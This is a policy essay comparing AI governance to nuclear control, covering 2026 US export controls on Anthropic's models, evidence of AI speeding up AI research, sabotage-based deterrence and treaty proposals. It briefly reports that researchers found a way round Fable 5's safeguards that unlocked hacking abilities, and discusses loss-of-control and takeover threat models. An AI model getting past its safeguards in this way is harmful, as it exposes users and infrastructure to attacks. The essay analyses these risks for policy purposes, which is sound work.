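Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took a position between government and private control. In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, Derek Thompson (2026) asked him why private companies should build AI for profit if it resembles nuclear weapons, which no American company may build for itself. Clark compared AI to a factory that produces cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at once. He said society should decide which products people can have, and companies should work with the government to remove the rest. He cited Anthropic's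 work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's warheads, to test its models for knowledge of nuclear weapons.

This explains why a government might restrict some of a model's abilities and leave the others alone, but not why the company should control the model's production. In 1946, Congress did not let private owners operate plutonium plants in exchange for a promise to keep the dangerous output off the market. Clark's approach needs an outside inspector with the power to stop production.

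### Checks on companies and on presidents

Amodei proposed such an inspector in his June 2026 essay. He would regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or withdraw a model that failed, but only because of those dangers, and the law would have to protect companies from political favouritism. Amodei says more aggressive rules may become necessary if models come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials".

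The aviation comparison suits a useful product that can kill people by accident, but it also shows how inspection can fail. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Independent testing would be just as important for AI, especially when the proposal comes from the head of a company that would have to pass the tests.

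Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He wants companies to have stronger internal checks than usual, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas...* (2026) reports that, under the structure in Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public, the trust elects most of the board, but a single share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

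Moving decisions about AI from a company to the government may replace one powerful individual with another. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with leaving the decision to one person. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to make it. An American president who also decided which AI models people could use would have sole control over a second powerful technology, and would use that control far more often.

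### How a voluntary scheme came to resemble licensing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, to set up a testing scheme for advanced AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

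Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, and only selected defenders could use it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
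| 26 June | Officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. At the government's request, OpenAI offers its new GPT-5.6 only to selected partners |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 |

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and officials accused Anthropic of "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a method that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes this, saying that the method led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case,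 to write code demonstrating an attack, and that every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but other researchers could check its claim that weaker models could do the same work.

The US Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement for Anthropic's Fable 5 after the company made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, quick warnings about ways round their safeguards, and computing power for official tests. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to restrict one model while similar ones remain available. But the requirement may also have pressured Anthropic to make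 these commitments.

Organisations that disagree about much else have called the result licensing. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the supposedly voluntary scheme as an involuntary system of approval. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached the same view in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). That paper accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects that officials could secretly favour their allies, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the other. No published rule would have stopped officials from doing this, though they had not publicly done so.

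The government reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. Officials were still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the details of hacking tests classified but publishing a simple threshold, so that developers know whether the government will review their model.

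Reactor licensing after 1954 also gave officials power over private companies, but Congress had authorised it, and the Detroit unions could take the commission to court. The 2026 arrangement rests largely on executive discretion, which Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes as typical of how the Trump administration regulates. Members of Congress have proposed laws that would require independent audits and security tests. Such a law could let the government act quickly against a dangerous model and still make officials justify their decision to a judge.

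### What happens to ordinary users

Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A weapons factory can follow this rule because the employer knows every worker's nationality, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities as they logged in. It therefore cut off everyone, including the Americans whom the order allowed to use the models. Froman noted in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (2026) that he had to write his newsletter without Fable 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who would normally help to fix a flaw in a model.

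Companies could prepare for another such order by checking passports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to control access by nationality. Such checks would let more Americans keep using AI models during a ban, but would make millions of people identify themselves to use a writing or programming tool. They would also do little to stop an American criminal or a foreign spy with a stolen identity.

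Filtering requests is more precise, but it also affects many legitimate users. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and acknowledged that it also interrupted more harmless programming work. Suppose users send 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 99 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest would stop 99 attacks and about 100,000 legitimate requests. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model, which makes each mistake less harmful. Weapons inspectors rarely face this problem because few people have a legitimate reason to seek a warhead.

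A ban on publishing a model's weights would raise the constitutional questions that ended the encryption controls. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing system protect speech.

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran both models on computers it could control. Officials could not have withdrawn an open model in the same way, although Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if applied at the right points. Such an emergency order therefore most burdens companies that keep their weights private and can watch for misuse. Someone who had downloaded a Chinese model could have kept using it throughout the 19 days Fable 5 was offline.

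## Could AI become enough like a weapon for nuclear-style control to fit?

One of AI Frontiers' main reasons for rejecting nuclear-style control of AI is that the two technologies differ in strategic value. It calls the value of nuclear weapons binary, since a state either has them or doesn't, and the value of AI continuous, like that of aircraft carriers, machine guns or electricity. It allows an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, which might give its creator a lasting lead over everyone else. The article calls this idea ambiguous and unproven.

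Even this exception would not make AI much like the bomb. Nuclear weapons are useful to a state even if it builds them late. North Korea first tested one 61 years after the United States did, and other states now have far more reason to avoid a war with it. If the first state to build superintelligence gained a permanent lead, the second might gain very little. States would then have a stronger reason to race than they had in the 1940s, and the leader would have less reason to accept limits.

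### How a lead might become decisive

The argument for a decisive lead has five steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, and this loop does not soon level off.
3. The leading developer pulls ahead faster than its rivals can copy it.
4. A government turns that lead into military dominance.
5. The dominance lasts.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the loop an "intelligence recursion" once AI research runs without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Experiments would still take time and chips, so progress would not become a million times faster. But they point out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

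Faster progress makes a short lead more valuable. Suppose a rival is always d months behind and both sides progress at s times the old rate. The gap between them is then s × d months of progress at the old rate. At double speed, a three-month lead equals six months of old-rate progress, and at ten times the speed it equals 30 months. But the rival still reaches each level three months after the leader, so the leader has no more time to use its advantage. The lead grows longer only if the rival does not speed up too. At double speed against a rival still working at the old rate, a three-month lead would grow to 15 months after a year.

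### The evidence from November 2026

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

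The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot fully check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

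Whether the loop will keep going is much less clear. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who expects such a process to go very badly, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. He says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But one doubling of the pace does not establish a feedback loop, which would need the pace to keep rising.

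OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure a model's errors by its loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although it would show competitors where the company stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

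This change may have little to do with AI doing research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems in about March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The post offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. If this is right, OpenAI was partly catching up, and the loss should fall more slowly once it has finished.

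Neither company's data show a leader pulling away. Both report fast progress, and in early December the best open model was only about three months behind the best public closed one. Secrecy may not protect a lead for long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study by Toby Ord of how Soviet spies got around the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that even with equally strict security, an AI leader's key ideas would leak and its rivals would stay close behind. But nobody outside the companies can compare their unreleased models, so a larger gap could already exist.

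### From a technical lead to military dominance

The November figures also contain no evidence about weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of military advantage. A state might gain a cyber weapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's power grid and other infrastructure, while the rival kept its nuclear deterrent. Complete dominance would also require overcoming that deterrent, for instance by locating every missile submarine or intercepting every missile.

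That would be very hard to do reliably. Suppose a rival has 100 warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the attacker had a 99.9 per cent chance of success against each warhead, it would still have about a one in ten chance of missing at least one. The chances would not be independent, because a discovery that made submarines easy to detect could expose all of them at once. But the attacker could not rehearse against the rival's real forces without starting a war.

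The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until August 1949, but this monopoly did not give it control over the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. The Americans had only about 50 bombs and did not want another war. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that superintelligence is more than a new weapon because it could speed up all later military research. It might help its owner keep the lead, as the bomb did not. This is possible, but armies would still need to build the resulting weapons, and they took decades to absorb electricity.

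Governments may act on the fear of a decisive lead even if nobody could achieve one. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think this fear could keep the peace. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a state that raced for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They model the idea on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They think MAIM already describes relations between the United States and China, without any treaty. A rival could respond in increasingly severe steps:

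1. Spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power supply by computer.
4. Bomb data centres or power stations.
5. Attack many sites or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

They want states to explain in advance what would provoke each step, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want states to agree not to fortify these data centres, much as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences kept both superpowers vulnerable.

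The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on red lines. A missile launch is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly happens on company computers. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a state might miss a real advance or sabotage a harmless project.

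Events at Anthropic support these objections. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only public models could argue that the general rate of progress had not changed, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Even people with inside access disagreed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same judgement with less information, and then decide whether to attack.

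A state must also be able to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that one enormous project would be vulnerable. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in. RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined the proposal, and a later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that the basic threat is not credible unless a state is prepared to use nuclear weapons. Sabotage may only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Similarly, an AI developer can restore a spoiled training run from a saved copy.

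The threat of nuclear retaliation works if nobody ever has to carry it out, whereas states might sabotage AI projects regularly because the victim would survive. The victim would then have to decide whether to strike back, possibly without knowing who was responsible. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists difficult attribution and an uncertain ability to retaliate among the ways MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor is a closer parallel than mutual assured destruction, and Iraq responded by secretly expanding its weapons effort.

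*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal, arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. States would therefore probably threaten sabotage anyway, and the right stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. This is a persuasive reason to prepare for sabotage, but a less persuasive reason to rely on it. One of the measures is inspection, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a project and report only whether it was dangerous. States would therefore need much the same verification to make sabotage a stable deterrent as they would for a treaty.

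The Cold War can also support the opposite advice. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient, partly so that an attack on it would achieve less. Similarly, nuclear submarines meant that neither side could hope to win by striking first. MAIM instead needs data centres to stay vulnerable, as cities did under mutual assured destruction. The nuclear comparison cannot settle which strategy is right, because a large data centre is both a threat to rivals and something its owner would want to protect.

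### Agencies and treaties on the nuclear model

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has suggested an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested an AI version of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as an example, AI Frontiers reports. The commission can shut down a reactor, while the IAEA depends on a government's consent.

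Hatz finds that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limitations. Software is harder to track than uranium, private companies do most of the work, and AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to persuade governments of the danger. Setting up such an agency could also take too long. The IAEA started work in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima, and the Nonproliferation Treaty that gave it most of its inspection work did not take effect until 1970.

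Other proposals borrow the nuclear treaty's bargain of restraint in return for civilian technology. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe's plan for a group of states that would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. A proposal called "NPT+" would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with rules on its use and a way to share the benefits. Both plans could leave a few rich states in charge, a complaint many countries also make about the treaty.

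Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues draw a less hopeful lesson in a RAND study that Hatz also reviews. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Nonproliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would be. On this view, China is unlikely to sign a treaty that preserves an American lead.

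A treaty to halt superintelligence would require more of the leading states than the Nonproliferation Treaty did, because it would stop every country, including the leader, whereas the Nonproliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted one such agreement in 2025, thinks nobody would win a race to build superintelligence anyway. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's researchers say they believe that smarter-than-human AI will cause "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anybody builds it this decade.

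### Would a limit on the frontier leave ordinary uses free?

Nuclear-style control might fit AI at first. A halt to more powerful models would still let hospitals and accountants use existing ones, which makes a frontier limit more attractive than a ban on AI. Uranium controls are similar, since power stations can run on fuel far below weapons grade.

But there is no comparable gap between the AI that customers want and the AI that governments fear. Companies sell their best models to the public, and the most advanced model of one year is an ordinary product a year or two later. Any limit on computing power would also have to fall as algorithms improve, because training an equally capable model would take fewer operations. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. It would also monitor any cluster of chips more powerful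 than 16 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit. Such rules would affect many universities and small companies.

AI companies have discussed limits based on loss, which measures how well a model performs rather than how much computing produced it, so better algorithms would not erode such limits in the same way. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for "common limits" that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss record in reply, but warned that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific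 problems, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make a model much more capable. Outsiders would also need access to the model and an agreed set of test text to check its loss.

A limit on training would still let companies use permitted models to do AI research. A programmer building a shopping website and a researcher designing a better training method may both ask the same model to write code. To slow the feedback loop, governments would also have to restrict some research, as MIRI's draft proposes. These restrictions would resemble the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapon designs, but would cover a much larger field whose methods are already widely known.

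### Why would the leader sign?

A government that expects to win will accept a limit only if racing looks worse. A mathematical model from RAND treats the choice as a trade-off between the benefits of arriving first and the risks of going faster. A simpler invented example gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose winning is worth 100 units to a state, losing to its rival is worth −100, and an agreement that both sides keep is worth 20. Let p be the state's chance of winning, x the chance that the race ends in a loss of control over AI, and C the value of that outcome. Racing is then worth

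(1 − x) × (100p − 100(1 − p)) + xC

A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning values the race at 60 units if there is no risk of losing control. How much risk it will accept depends on how bad it thinks losing control would be.

| The leader's view of losing control | C | The leader prefers an agreement if x is above |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as losing to the rival | −100 | 25% |
| Twice as bad | −200 | 15% |
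| Ten times as bad | −1,000 | 4% |

The rival, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, prefers the agreement at any level of risk. The leader may therefore suspect that the rival's safety arguments are a way to catch up. The threat of sabotage could make the agreement more attractive to the leader. If it cut the leader's chance of winning to 60 per cent, racing would be worth no more to the leader than the agreement, even with no risk of losing control.

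Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials will accept very high risks. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than nuclear war. Manhattan Project scientists were more careful. When some worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper discussed in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, argues that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. The more power a government expects to gain by winning, the more reason its rivals have to attack first, and the harder the system would be to control. This argument is strong if a leader believes that superintelligence is close and would be very powerful. A leader who expects gradual progress has much less reason to sign an arms control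 agreement, but also less reason to race recklessly.

A very large prize would also make cheating harder to deter. In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's model, a state would build a secret weapon worth 50 units unless its chance of being caught was at least 44 per cent. If the weapon were worth 100 units, a state that cheated would expect to gain 9 units and could lose only 8, so even certain detection would not deter it. A treaty would need larger shared benefits, tougher punishment or a smaller chance that a secret effort would succeed.

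Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, agrees that any treaty would be open to cheating because the potential gains are so large. He proposes that states publicly declare that a cheater should lose more than it gained, partly to guide any future superintelligence on how to remedy the cheating. The declaration would be easy to make, but it would deter a cheater only if the cheater expected its own AI to follow humanity's stated wishes rather than its maker's.

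### Borrowing a method without assuming the same situation

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that experts and officials often compare superintelligence to the first atomic bombs. Hatz defends a limited use of such comparisons. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some use nuclear ideas such as deterrence to describe rivalry more precisely. Others study failures such as the Baruch Plan to learn what to avoid, or cite bold proposals from the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered international control before.

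This fairly answers critics who think a list of differences settles the matter, but it does not show that the lessons are correct. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so her sample favours people who found the comparison useful. The argument from bold proposals is the weakest of the three, since the 1946 plans were never carried out.

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, Kissinger and Allison also drew on nuclear history but pointed out its limits. They noted that private companies lead in AI, that AI is digital, and that it advances too fast for negotiations as long as those of the Cold War. They still wanted American and Chinese leaders to begin talks, which can take place even if AI does not resemble a nuclear weapon.

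A nuclear method can suit AI if the conditions that made it work are present, even when the rest of the situation is different.

| Nuclear method | What it depended on | Does AI offer the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting and inspection | A scarce physical material and a willing host | Partly, for large clusters of chips |
| The Nonproliferation Treaty's bargain | Leading powers that all wanted to stop the spread | Not yet |
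| Mutual assured destruction | Weapons that would survive a first strike | No, because sabotage needs vulnerable targets |
| Locks on weapons | An owner who controls every copy | For closed models, but not for downloaded ones |

Rivals in AI could also share safety technology, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Ding's study of such cooperation, which Hatz summarises, found that simple safety devices were easier to share. More complex ones required experts to work closely together and trust each other, because each side might reveal something sensitive. Many AI safeguards would be hard to share for the same reason. A company that explains exactly how its filter catches dangerous requests may also teach a rival's hackers how to get past it.
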